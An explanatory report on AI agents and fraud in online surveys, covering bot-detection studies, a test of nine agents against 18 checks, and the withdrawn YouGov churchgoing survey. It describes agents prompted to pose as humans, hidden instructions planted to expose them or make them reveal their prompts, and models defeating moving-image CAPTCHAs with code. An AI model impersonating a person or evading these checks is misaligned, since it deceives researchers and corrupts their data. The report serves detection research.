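One paper attributed an even larger share, 97% of a set of responses, to bots. Justin Sulik, who worked on a reply to the paper, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that such a figure is not feasible. He expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

### Prolific's authenticity check

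The browser test in the study by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues is a commercial product, which Prolific calls a bot authenticity check. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes how the company validated it. Prolific recruited 125 of its participants with the highest approval ratings and had five AI agents complete the same survey 25 times each. Four of the agents were based on commercial products, and Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to avoid detection. The check caught the agents every time and flagged none of the people. Gordon later told Retraction Watch that there were 124 human surveys.

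All 124 people in the validation passed the check, which rules out a false-positive rate above about 2.4% at the usual 95% confidence level but does not prove that the rate is zero. If the check wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, the chance that all 124 would pass is 0.976^124, or about 5%.

That remaining uncertainty matters most when machines are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 respondents are machines and the check catches them all. With a false-positive rate of 2.4%, it also flags about 238 of the 9,900 people, so about 30% of the 338 flagged respondents are machines. A researcher who rejected all 338 would refuse payment to more than twice as many people as machines. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that about 40% of respondents on MTurk are machines. At that share, with the same error rate, about 96% of the flags would be correct.

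The larger study puts a tighter limit on the check's false-positive rate than the validation does. If the check wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, it should have flagged well over 100 of the 4,800 or so respondents outside MTurk, even if none of them were machines. It flagged fewer than 48, so the false-positive rate for the people in those samples is probably below 1%. But all of those flags could be false alarms, so the result is compatible with there being no machines on the other platforms.

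The number of machines the check missed is harder to estimate. Prolific tested it on 125 completed surveys, but these came from only five agents, and 25 runs of one agent are weak evidence of how well the check would catch another. Still, the check would have to miss nine out of ten machines for 10% of respondents to be machines when it flagged only 1%. An agent designed to evade the check might escape it that often, but there is no evidence that such agents are common.

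The choice of participants is another limitation. Prolific assumed that the participants in its validation were human because they had high approval ratings, whereas Zhang and colleagues met their participants. The larger study also recruited people with high approval ratings, according to Retraction Watch, so its results may not apply to studies that accept anyone.

### People who use AI for some of their answers

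Estimates of assisted responses are often much higher, and news reports and research papers sometimes quote them as if they measured AI agents. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants reported using language models to help them answer open-ended questions. According to an account of the study by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than 10% said very frequently. The 34% is therefore the share of people who ever use AI this way, and the share of answers written with AI could be much lower.

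Another widely quoted figure, 45%, comes from one laboratory. In a 2025 preprint, Rilla and colleagues reported that up to 45% of submissions contained responses evidently produced with AI. The journal version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), reports more narrowly that 45% of participants in one pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Many of the answers looked AI-generated, but people also copy and paste for other reasons. When the laboratory blocked pasting and added bot checks for its main study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% gave a keyword that only software reading hidden text should have seen.

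Studies with stricter criteria found less AI assistance on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Nearly a third of their participants copied or pasted at least once, but Xu and Malkin counted people as probable AI users only if they copied survey text and pasted at least ten words of outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%). Xu and Malkin found no one using an agent to operate the browser.

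*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants with their final answers. About 9% had submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, even though the studies included measures to discourage cheating. This is close to Xu and Malkin's 8%, although some of the text may have come from another person or a website rather than a chatbot. The paper estimated by simulation that cheating at this level could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%.

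When asked directly whether they used AI, people can give very different answers depending on what they think is at stake. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI in the survey, even those whose copying and pasting looked suspicious. Sehgal and colleagues avoided this problem by matching Prolific records with donated ChatGPT histories, but this works only for people willing to donate them.

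### The dispute between Westwood and Rothschild

Rothschild and colleagues wrote their letter partly in response to Westwood and Frederick's audit. They submitted it to PNAS in February 2026 and published it themselves after the journal rejected it in May. They accept that AI poses challenges for surveys but say that evidence of widespread contamination is missing. Researchers already have ways to discourage people from using AI, such as asking them not to. Westwood and Frederick do not report using any, so the number of responses they flagged may be higher than a typical researcher would see. The letter also says that Westwood and Frederick did not provide their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis.

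Their other main argument is that an agent able to pass one survey may not go undetected in a managed panel, where the platform can look for patterns across many accounts. Zhang and colleagues, who were not part of the dispute, lend this some support. They examined how platforms with low failure rates enrol people and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

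Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the Prolific study. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that outside researchers cannot verify the results because the company has not made its check available to them.

Prolific has a considerable stake in the study's findings. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), the company's chief executive cites the finding that agents are rare outside MTurk. He also uses the study to argue that direct panels such as Prolific cost $8.26 per good respondent, compared with $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific promises to pay customers twice the cost of any response given by an AI agent. It claims on its sales page that the study "proves" fears about AI agents are overblown, a much stronger claim than a low flag rate from a closed test can justify.

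Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run his agent against the check. This would be useful, but it would test only one agent. Publishing the check would allow more testing, but would also let people practise evading it. Prolific could instead give independent researchers confidential access to it, so that they could try agents the company had not chosen.

For Prolific, the evidence mostly favours Rothschild's side. Zhang and colleagues, who published their data and materials, gave their tests to people in person to measure the false-positive rate. They could not distinguish Prolific's failure rate from the rate among those people. The typing test alone flagged only 1.5% of Prolific respondents, close to the figure from the company's own study.

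The two sets of results are harder to reconcile on other platforms. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14% of respondents on Clickworker and 20% on the Qualtrics panel, while Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues found rates above 1% only on MTurk. Zhang and colleagues' tests may also have flagged people who pasted text or looked up answers, which a test for automated browsers would not detect. Tchernichovski and Jacoby observe that the differences between platforms follow long-standing differences in data quality, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, some agents may have evaded Prolific's check. Giving both sets of tests to the same respondents would help distinguish between these explanations.

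### Open surveys and cheaper agents

Low rates on managed panels are weak evidence about surveys that anyone with a link can take. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that researchers advertised through clinics, professional groups and social media in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. Such fast growth is implausible for real patients, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, though this is not a measured rate.

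These measurements may also soon be out of date. MTurk, which had the worst results in every comparison, announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Agents are also becoming cheaper. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested freely available agents that can run on a person's own computer for the price of electricity. The paper accepts that the estimated number of agents on most platforms is low, but argues that this is a poor guide to the future because it is partly due to low pay and high running costs. Gordon, who thinks human data quality is the bigger problem, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

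## Testing nine AI agents against survey detection checks

Estimates of how many survey respondents are machines depend on the checks used to find them. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, published in September 2026, Raluca Rilla, Anne-Marie Nussberger, Rui Mata and Dirk Wulff tried 18 checks on nine AI agents. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine.

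### The survey and the agents

The team used a survey about attitudes to AI that 3,242 people in the United States had already taken on Prolific in late 2025. Respondents typed up to five words or phrases they associated with "artificial intelligence", rated their trust in AI, among other things, from 0 to 10, and explained one of their ratings in writing. In January and February 2026, each agent completed the same survey 40 times, for 360 runs in total.

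Each agent's language model works through a framework, the software that presents the web page to it and carries out its clicks and typing. The team grouped the agents by how much of this was proprietary:

- Three open agents paired a freely downloadable model (Devstral Small 2, Ministral 3 or Qwen 3 Coder) with a free browser extension. They ran on a single computer with a high-end graphics card.
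- Two mixed agents used the same extension with a commercial model, either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- Four closed agents were commercial products that run on their makers' servers: Browser Use, Perplexity Comet, GPT Agent and Manus.

The closed agents could look at screenshots of the page, while the open and mixed ones could only read its code. Every agent received the same long prompt, which gave it an age and a gender and told it to pass as human, ignore embedded commands and type its answers rather than paste them. In many of the failures, therefore, the agent did not follow its operator's instructions.

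### How the checks work

Two of the checks screen the visit and ignore the survey answers. Cloudflare, a web security service, looks for internet addresses and browser details typical of automated visitors. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably human), based partly on the visitor's behaviour and history. The team counted a score of 0.5 or lower as a failure.

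Interaction logging records events such as copying, pasting and right-clicking. It can expose software that inserts a whole answer at once instead of typing it as a person would. The two timing measures, one for the whole survey and one for individual text boxes, are both based on the time people need to read and type.

Some checks used content that software can read in a page's code but a sighted person would not see. The team added a fully transparent checkbox that software could tick, and hid six instructions in nearly white text, outside the visible page or inside a box too small to display them. Three instructions told the respondent to write something odd, such as that mango was their favourite ice cream flavour, and three asked any bot to reveal its prompt.

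The visual illusion check used a drawing of a duck in the style of the famous picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Vision models often mistake such drawings for the illusion itself. In a disclosure question, the team asked respondents whether they had used AI and assured them that the answer would not affect their pay. The team also compared the agents' written answers with people's.

### Failures by type of agent

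The table gives the share of runs that failed each of the main checks, calculated from the results for individual agents.

| Check | Open agents | Mixed agents | Closed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 16% | 0% | 65% |
| Attempted to paste | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Ticked the invisible checkbox | 60% | 88% | 44% |
| Obeyed the instruction in the tiny box | 100% | 100% | 0% |
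| Reported an illusion | 19% | 11% | 11% |
| Admitted using AI | 0% | 20% | 2.5% |

The other five hidden instructions caught one run in total. The invisible checkbox was the only check that every agent failed at least once, but GPT Agent ticked it in only one of 40 runs.

Each agent had one check that it failed every time. All five open and mixed agents followed the instruction in the tiny box, reCAPTCHA flagged Browser Use and Manus, and Comet and GPT Agent tried to paste. Together, those three checks would have caught all 360 runs. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of check, though it is easy to find a combination that works after seeing the results, and another agent might pass all three.

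Some of the zeros and low figures are misleading. The team left a tenth agent, Skyvern, out of the main sample because Cloudflare stopped it from reaching the survey. The open and mixed agents could not see the duck, so they were probably guessing when they passed the illusion check. GPT-4o passed it 40 times out of 40. The instruction in the tiny box was on the feedback page at the end, while the two other instructions to write something odd were next to the word-association questions, so its position may have mattered more than how the team hid it.

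The team did not report how often people failed these checks. Gordon did so for a partly overlapping set, which he tried on Prolific's 125 trusted participants and five agents:

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA, with a threshold of 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that people should be unable to answer | 47% | 31% |
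| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% |

Prolific was promoting its own checker, so it had a reason to make the alternatives look bad, but its figures help explain why reCAPTCHA caught only about a third of the runs in the larger test. The agents Prolific tested scored 0.69 on average on reCAPTCHA, which fails at a threshold of 0.9 but passes at 0.5. The stricter threshold catches more agents but also flags more people. Mouse tracking did well because people moved the cursor about 85 times per page, while most agents moved it 6 to 10 times, but Gordon notes that researchers would have to set new thresholds for each survey.

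### What written answers reveal

Rilla and her co-authors found that written answers separated agents from people best. They used a program that converts each answer into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and style, and then measured how far the agents' average lay from the human average:

distance = √( Σ (human mean − agent mean)² / variance )

The sum includes all the numbers that describe an answer. The median distance was 21.1 for open agents, 16.9 for mixed agents and 16.0 for closed agents. Distances were much smaller for behaviour and ratings, and the open agents' response times were closer to people's than the closed agents' were.

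The comparison exaggerates the advantage of text, because a written answer contributes 1,024 terms to the sum and a rating contributes one. A gap of half a standard deviation on every term produces a distance of 0.5 for a rating and 16 for a text. On a text measure, the average for 40 randomly chosen people would typically be about 5 away from the average for everyone else. The agents' distances are well above that, so their writing did differ from people's. But the figures describe averages over many answers, so they do not show how many individual answers could be classified correctly.

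Xu and Malkin offer more direct evidence that short written answers can help detect AI use. They asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. They suspected 46 respondents of using AI, mainly because of copying and pasting. Of these, 16 chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. The others most often chose someone they knew, such as a relative who had died. When asked the shape of a red ball, most suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". A person might also choose Turing, so one such answer proves little.

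### The cost of a completed survey

The open agents cost nothing beyond electricity once the computer was set up. Each survey cost $0.04 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, just under $0.05 with Browser Use, $0.50 with Comet or GPT Agent, $0.60 with GPT-4o and $1.81 with Manus. The human participants earned £0.75, or about a dollar, so every agent except Manus cost less to run than a participant earned.

Free local agents weaken the argument that low pay deters fraud, mainly because they take less effort to set up. Westwood had to build his agent, while the open agents use software that anyone can install. A local agent also doesn't depend on a company that could suspend the user's account. The saving in fees matters less, since reducing the cost from five cents to almost nothing adds little to the profit on a survey that pays a dollar.

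Detection is still a deterrent, since neither study found an agent that was both cheap and undetected. All the open agents followed a hidden instruction on every run, and the one agent that evaded every test in the comparison of seven platforms cost far more than the survey paid. However, the team did not train its agents to evade the checks, and several of the models were already old when tested, so cheap agents may be able to do more than these results show.

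### Agents that refuse or identify themselves

The agents that Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026 deceived much less often. They ran Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 90 times each on their drone survey. Gemini refused every time because the consent form made clear that the survey was meant for people. Claude finished 35 surveys and Perplexity 28. In 61 of those 63, the agent reported using AI, though it twice named the wrong product.

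Asking respondents not to use AI also had a strong effect on the agents. Claude refused all 30 times. Perplexity finished 7 of 30 surveys, each time choosing the option that it could not guarantee avoiding AI. Among human participants on Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 8% to zero after the same request, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance.

The prompts probably explain most of the difference from Rilla's results. Xu and Malkin used prompts of about a sentence, such as "Fill out the survey for me", while Rilla's team supplied a detailed human character and told the agent to protect it. Perplexity's agent, which was tested in both studies at about the same time, admitted using AI in 27 of 28 completed surveys after the short prompts and in 8% of runs after the long one. Rilla's team also left out GensparkAI, which refused on ethical grounds, so the team's table contains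 only agents that agreed to take the survey.

Telling an agent to avoid detection did not always work. When Xu and Malkin asked agents to complete a survey "naturally without being detected", Claude and Perplexity finished the ordinary version less often than when they were given the plain request. A disclosure question and a request not to use AI therefore seem worth including. They are likely to stop someone like the manager in Miami, who gives his browser a quick instruction, but much less likely to stop an operator who has prepared a persona.

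### Moving images that models could not read

A different approach is to give respondents a task that is easy for people but hard for models. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hid a number in a short video. The number and its background have the same random pattern of black and white pixels but move differently. A person can see the number while the video plays, but a paused frame looks like noise.

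In an online survey, 181 of 182 people typed the right number, taking 10.7 seconds on average, including the time to read the instructions. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed all ten attempts, and explaining the trick to them did not help. Gemini invented numbers, and GPT-5-Thinking wrote several programs to analyse the video before giving up. This was a small test, since Bleeker and Gotsch used the same number, 243, for every attempt.

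Newer models at first did no better on tests of the same kind. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced 27 kinds of CAPTCHA, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 never solved the one with hidden moving text, which people always solved. Some older puzzles no longer offered any protection. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved one about selecting animals every time.

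In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave respondents six answers to choose from, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. People scored 99.6%. Agents using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a browser scored between 13.8% and 16.8%. When the researchers removed the moving background from the hidden text, the same three models scored at least 96% on it, which shows that they could read the letters and operate the page. Giving the models ten frames per second instead of screenshots barely improved their results on the full test.

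The first signs of a change came in July 2026 with Ghost Font, a program that hides a short message among moving dots. Its designer, Eric Lu, tried it on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both failed to read the message, according to Popular Science. But some users who uploaded a recording reported that Fable and GPT-5.6 recovered the message by writing code to compare the frames. Other users reported success after mistaking a decoy built into the video for the real text.

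None of these informal trials used DOT-BI itself, but they suggest that newer models can pass this kind of test if they have the video and can run their own code. Bleeker and Gotsch expected a specialised program to do the same. An agent that sees only occasional screenshots would still have trouble. A pollster could use a moving image as one check among several, but should test it again whenever agents change how they handle video.

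### Identity checks and account histories

All these checks apply to a single completed survey. A panel company can also check who owns the account, typically by comparing an official document with a selfie. If the company allows only one account per person, someone running 100 agents needs 100 people's documents, even if the agents are free. Rilla and her three co-authors recommend stronger identity and account verification by platforms, along with multiple checks within surveys.

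In Xu and Malkin's basic survey, 41% of participants on MTurk came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that some of the MTurk participants were working together or were the same person.

Approval ratings are a weaker safeguard. Xu and Malkin required a rating above 98% on both platforms, yet suspected AI use was far more common on MTurk than on Prolific. The rating reflects whether earlier customers accepted someone's work, so a person could earn an excellent rating with AI answers if those customers did not look for AI. Xu and Malkin suspect that Prolific's complicated rules for rejecting work lead researchers to report too few cases. They want platforms to make reporting easier and stop people from escaping a bad record by opening a new account.

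None of this stops a verified person from handing the survey to an agent, as the manager in Miami did, because the document, the selfie, the device and the account history are all genuine. Proof-of-personhood credentials, which certify that an account belongs to one unique human, don't prevent this either.

To address delegation, a platform has to observe the survey while someone takes it. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers like those that universities use for online exams, which block other programs. As a last resort, they suggest requiring people to record their screens, though they acknowledge that this is more invasive and people could still get around it. Screen recording may be reasonable for a well-paid study, but many honest people would probably decline it for a five-minute poll, and those who agreed might differ from those who did not.

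### Burdens on honest respondents

Checks based on vision, such as DOT-BI, exclude blind respondents. Bleeker and Gotsch also warn that nobody has adequately studied whether DOT-BI could trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and they advise showing a warning first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can place a disproportionate burden on people with disabilities and suggest offering alternatives that use other senses. Those alternatives must also resist AI agents, or the agents will choose them instead.

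Hidden instructions can be just as unfair to blind people, many of whom use a screen reader, a program that reads out the content of a page from its code. It can read out text that is nearly white or outside the visible page, and it may announce a transparent checkbox labelled "Please confirm that you have read this." A careful blind respondent would tick the box and fail the check. Researchers should test hidden items with screen readers and not reject anyone for failing a single item.

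Some visual puzzles are difficult even for people with good eyesight. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a CAPTCHA from images that hide a word, animal or other target for the viewer to recognise. People solved it 66% of the time, and three models averaged 21%. The gap is large, but a survey that used this CAPTCHA as an entrance test would turn away about a third of real respondents. If attempts were independent, allowing a second one would raise the pass rates to about 88% for people and 37% for models.

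Someone answering in a second language might copy a question into a translation program, write an answer in their own language and paste the translation back. If the answer had at least ten words, this would meet Xu and Malkin's main criterion for suspected AI use, even though the opinion was the respondent's own. Their criteria could also flag people who write in a separate editor. Polished, detailed answers look suspicious too, and a grammar checker can polish anyone's writing.

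When Xu and Malkin tried blocking paste on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29% of responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question. They recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do. They suspect a block would work better on other platforms, but it would still inconvenience people whose dictation or translation software inserts text through the clipboard.

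Wrongly rejecting people can also bias the result. Suppose that 10% of respondents write in a second language and 70% of them support a proposal, compared with 50% of everyone else. True support is 52%. If a check removes half of the second-language writers and nobody else, measured support falls to about 51%. The error would be about the same if 2% of respondents were fake and all said no. Weighting could correct it, but only if the pollster had recorded which language people normally use.

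A rejected participant may also lose payment and get a lower approval rating. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected. Other researchers could also pay suspected participants unless several unrelated checks point to an agent, and report their results with and without the suspected responses.

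## The withdrawn YouGov survey of churchgoing

YouGov, a British polling company with a large opt-in panel, failed to apply fraud checks properly in a 2024 survey of churchgoing in England and Wales. The Bible Society, the Christian charity that commissioned the survey, used it to announce a religious revival among young people. Churches and newspapers repeated the finding for almost a year before the charity withdrew it in March 2026.

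### The claimed revival

*The Quiet Revival* (McAleer and Barward-Symmons, 2025) compared two online surveys that YouGov carried out for the Bible Society, one with 19,101 respondents in late 2018 and one with 13,146 in late 2024. It counted people as churchgoers if they identified as Christian and reported going to church at least once a month.

| Share who were churchgoers | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
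| All adults | 8% | 12% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 4% | 16% |
| Men aged 18 to 24 | 4% | 21% |
| Women aged 18 to 24 | 3% | 12% |

These figures implied that the number of adult churchgoers had grown from 3.7 million to 5.8 million. In the 2024 survey, the share of churchgoers among Black people aged 18 to 34 was 47%.

McAleer and Barward-Symmons called the samples "highly reliable" because their size gave a 1% margin of error. That margin covers only the chance variation in a random sample, and YouGov's respondents had volunteered for its panel. McAleer and Barward-Symmons also considered whether people might have answered untruthfully, but asked why that would have affected the 2024 survey and not the earlier one.

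### Use by churches and the press

The findings spread quickly. Church Times published *‘Dramatic growth’ in church attendance by young people, Bible Society research finds* (2025) on 8 April, the day the report came out. The Church of Norway's website has a copy prepared for a diocesan meeting on 21 May. In August, The Catholic Herald (2025) repeated the figures and quoted *The Times* as saying that "Jesus is making a comeback." Wyatt writes in the BBC article *Church attendance report pulled after YouGov finds 'fraudulent' responses* that many Christians came to accept the revival as fact.

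McAleer and Barward-Symmons also recommended to policymakers that planners of new towns make room for places of worship and that people working in mental health involve churches, for example through social prescribing, in which health services refer patients to community activities. Hansard's *Church Attendance* (2026) records a House of Commons question that February about attendance at Christmas. The question shows that MPs were interested in the subject, but not that they relied on the survey.

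Contrary evidence attracted much less attention. In December 2025, the political scientist John Curtice published a briefing that found no revival in another long-running survey. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*, from January 2026, found no media coverage of the briefing in the three weeks after it appeared. That same month, stories in *The Guardian* and on Sky News still cited the Bible Society's figures uncritically.

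### Surveys and church records that disagreed

Voas, an emeritus professor at University College London, has studied religious change for more than 25 years. In *Is there really a religious revival in England?*, he objected that the Bible Society had not engaged with a large body of evidence of religious decline. He pointed to two other surveys with very different results, one of which was also by YouGov.

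| Survey | Recruitment | Earlier result | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the Bible Society | Opt-in panel | 8% (2018) | 12% |
| YouGov for the British Election Study | Opt-in panel | 8.0% (2015) | 6.6% |
| British Social Attitudes | Random addresses | 12% (2018) | 9% |

All the percentages are for Christians who attend church at least monthly. The British Election Study is an academic project on voting, and its 2024 survey had about 30,000 respondents.

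Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data* (2025) reports that YouGov at the time attributed the gap between its two surveys to design and weighting. YouGov had weighted the election survey by interest in politics, which reduced the influence of politically engaged people, who also seem to go to church more. It had weighted the Bible Society survey by age and ethnicity together. Humanists UK campaigns for non-religious people and was hardly neutral, but it sensibly concluded that if a choice of weights could nearly double the result, neither survey was precise enough to establish a four-point rise.

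The Bible Society's figures implied that the number of adult Catholic churchgoers had grown by 112% between 2018 and 2024, but the Catholic Church's own count of weekly attendance fell by 27% between 2018 and 2023.

A Bible Society researcher, writing in Premier Christianity, defended the surveys as "massive by polling standards" and said they were one of several pieces of evidence for the same trend. But Pew found that much of the other polling also came from opt-in panels, which can have the same faults. In a YouGov poll in January 2025, for instance, 45% of 18- to 24-year-olds said they believed in God, up from 16% in mid-2021. In an earlier Pew study of American opt-in respondents, 12% of young adults claimed to be licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of people aged 65 and over. Agreement among several opt-in polls is therefore only weak evidence that young people are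 unusually religious.

### What YouGov found

YouGov's researchers rechecked the data when the survey first attracted attention and found no problem with the method. A later review with newer tools found fraudulent respondents in the groups that the survey had emphasised. YouGov reported that these respondents were more common than in its typical polls from that period, and numerous enough to shift the main result by "a few points". The Bible Society withdrew its report on 26 March 2026.

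YouGov said it had not administered some of its anti-fraud measures "in the optimal way". Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that its client, the Bible Society, complained that YouGov had not properly activated its quality controls, though it had repeatedly assured the charity that the results were sound. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, those controls should have kept out people outside the UK, people taking the survey more than once, and inattentive or random answers.

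This answers the question McAleer and Barward-Symmons asked about 2024. Paul Williams, the Bible Society's chief executive, said there were no concerns about the 2018 survey in *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*, an interview on the Christian blog Psephizo. The two surveys used the same questions and ran at the same time of year, but only the later one had faulty safeguards.

YouGov also blamed the design of the sample. Because churchgoing varies with ethnicity, YouGov had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity to get enough young people from each ethnic group. Genuine panel members in these groups are scarce, and fraudsters target groups that they expect to receive more surveys and rewards. The quotas therefore gave more influence to the part of the panel where fraud was most common.

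### How quotas and weights magnify fraud

A respondent's basic weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a group is 10% of the population but 5% of the sample, each member gets a weight of 2, so ten false respondents in that group count as twenty.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 50 from this group, and ten of them are false. The false respondents make up 1% of the sample but 2% of the weighted total. If 10% of the group's real members go to church and all ten false ones claim to, the survey's figure for the group will be 28%, and the national figure will be 1.8 points too high.

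A quota can do the same damage without any large weights. The pollster might insist on 100 people from the group and keep inviting more until it has them. If only 80 real people respond and 20 false ones take the remaining places, the group is still 20% false and the national error is still 1.8 points. But every weight is now 1, so an analyst who looks for extreme weights will see nothing wrong. With either method,

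national error = group's share of population × false share of group × (false answer − real answer)

which here is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90, or 1.8 points. Quotas for narrow groups are especially vulnerable because they have few places to fill. In a survey of 13,146 people, a group that is 1% of the population has about 131 places, and 40 false accounts would take 30% of them.

The contamination formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fraud could have produced the whole revival. If true churchgoing was still 8% and every false respondent claimed to be a churchgoer, false respondents would need to make up 4.3% of the weighted sample to raise the result to 12%. To raise the figure for 18- to 24-year-olds from 4% to 16%, they would need to make up 12.5% of that age group. If only half of the false respondents claimed to be churchgoers, these shares would rise to 9.5% and 26%.

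Respondents could have made such claims without any interest in religion. The survey offered nine frequencies of attendance, starting with "daily/almost daily", and five of them counted as at least monthly. Someone clicking at random would therefore have picked one of those five more than half the time, though they also had to identify as Christian to count as a churchgoer.

Fraud on this scale would have distorted the rest of the report even more than the headline. If false respondents raised churchgoing from 8% to 12%, at least a third of the apparent churchgoers were not genuine. McAleer and Barward-Symmons used this group to argue that churchgoers are happier, volunteer more and read the Bible more often. YouGov had recruited extra churchgoers to make this analysis more detailed. It then reduced their weight to match the level of churchgoing in the main sample. This kept them from raising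 the headline figure further, but could not correct a level that was already too high.

### Fraud, but not necessarily AI

YouGov did not publish the number of fraudulent respondents or a corrected estimate of churchgoing. It said it cannot apply all its newer checks to old data, so it cannot determine the full effect. A difference of "a few points" could account for most or all of a four-point rise, but this is an inference from the wording.

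YouGov did not attribute the fraud to AI agents. People lied about where they lived, took surveys twice and answered at random long before language models existed, and the survey ended almost a year before Westwood published his test. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* quotes Chris Curtis, who has worked for YouGov, as saying that such fraud usually involves one person running many "fake or semi-automated accounts" to collect the payments. Curtice warned in the same article that bots and AI are making accurate opt-in surveys harder, but he was speaking about polling in general. Although the case is not evidence that AI produced the false responses, it is good evidence of how such responses can reach churches, newspapers and policy advice.

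### Random samples as a check

The British Social Attitudes survey helped expose the error without identifying any false respondents. The research organisation NatCen runs it every year and selects people at random from a list of postal addresses. It found that 6% of people aged 18 to 34 were churchgoers in 2024, down from 8% in 2018. With 736 respondents in that age group, the margin of error on the 2024 figure is a little under two points before any adjustment for weighting. The Bible Society's figure for the same ages had risen from 4% to over 12%, so chance cannot explain the difference between the two surveys.

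A comparison like this shows that two surveys disagree but not why. Before March 2026, critics and defenders could still argue about question wording, weights and the merits of opt-in panels. Voas suggested in 2025 that some respondents might be bogus, but only YouGov had the information to confirm it. The Bible Society did not share the dataset with outside researchers, and YouGov did not give the Bible Society access to its fraud-detection tools.

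The British Social Attitudes survey also has weaknesses. It interviewed people face to face until 2020 and has mostly used online questionnaires since then. People may exaggerate their churchgoing to an interviewer, so the change could account for part of the fall since 2018. Results from 2021 onwards avoid this problem, though the pandemic depressed attendance in 2021. These results show no sign of a revival among people under 35, of whom 3% attended a Christian service weekly in 2021 and 4% in 2025, according to NatCen's *No revival in sight*.

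Small groups are a bigger problem. The share of people with a non-Christian religion who attended services weekly was 39% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, based on 206 and 254 respondents. NatCen had cautioned that the 2024 figure might not be reliable because the group was so small. A random sample of about 4,000 adults includes too few people from some groups, such as young Black men, to learn much about them, which is why the Bible Society wanted a large survey with special quotas.

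### What random recruitment costs

Pew argues that random recruitment protects its own polls because fraudsters cannot choose to join them, and anyone who cheated after being invited would earn very little. Pew recruits from a list of addresses, and a fraudster cannot add an invented young churchgoer to that list to fill a quota.

This protection is expensive because, according to Pew Research Center, it takes time and labour to persuade randomly chosen people to take part. Pew also lets people answer by telephone, because some groups are reluctant to go online. A pollster that needs thousands of young people from ethnic minorities would have to write to a very large number of addresses, and those who replied might still differ from those who did not. Random selection also doesn't make people answer accurately. Even the British Social Attitudes results are well above the churches' own attendance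 counts, perhaps because respondents want to seem more observant than they are.

Random sampling for every poll would therefore be hard to afford. It is cheaper to check a surprising opt-in result against an existing random survey before publishing it. That would have been simple here, because the British Social Attitudes survey had asked about churchgoing for years and makes its data public.

### The repeat survey

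The Bible Society still says interest in Christianity is growing. After the withdrawal, it published a new report based on other evidence, such as rising Bible sales and a survey in which young Christians attended church more often than older ones. NatCen also found this gap, though a smaller one. In 2025, 26% of Christians under 35 attended monthly, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. But a similar gap existed before the pandemic, when attendance was higher in both groups. Some congregations may look younger only because they have lost older members. Weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over fell from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025.

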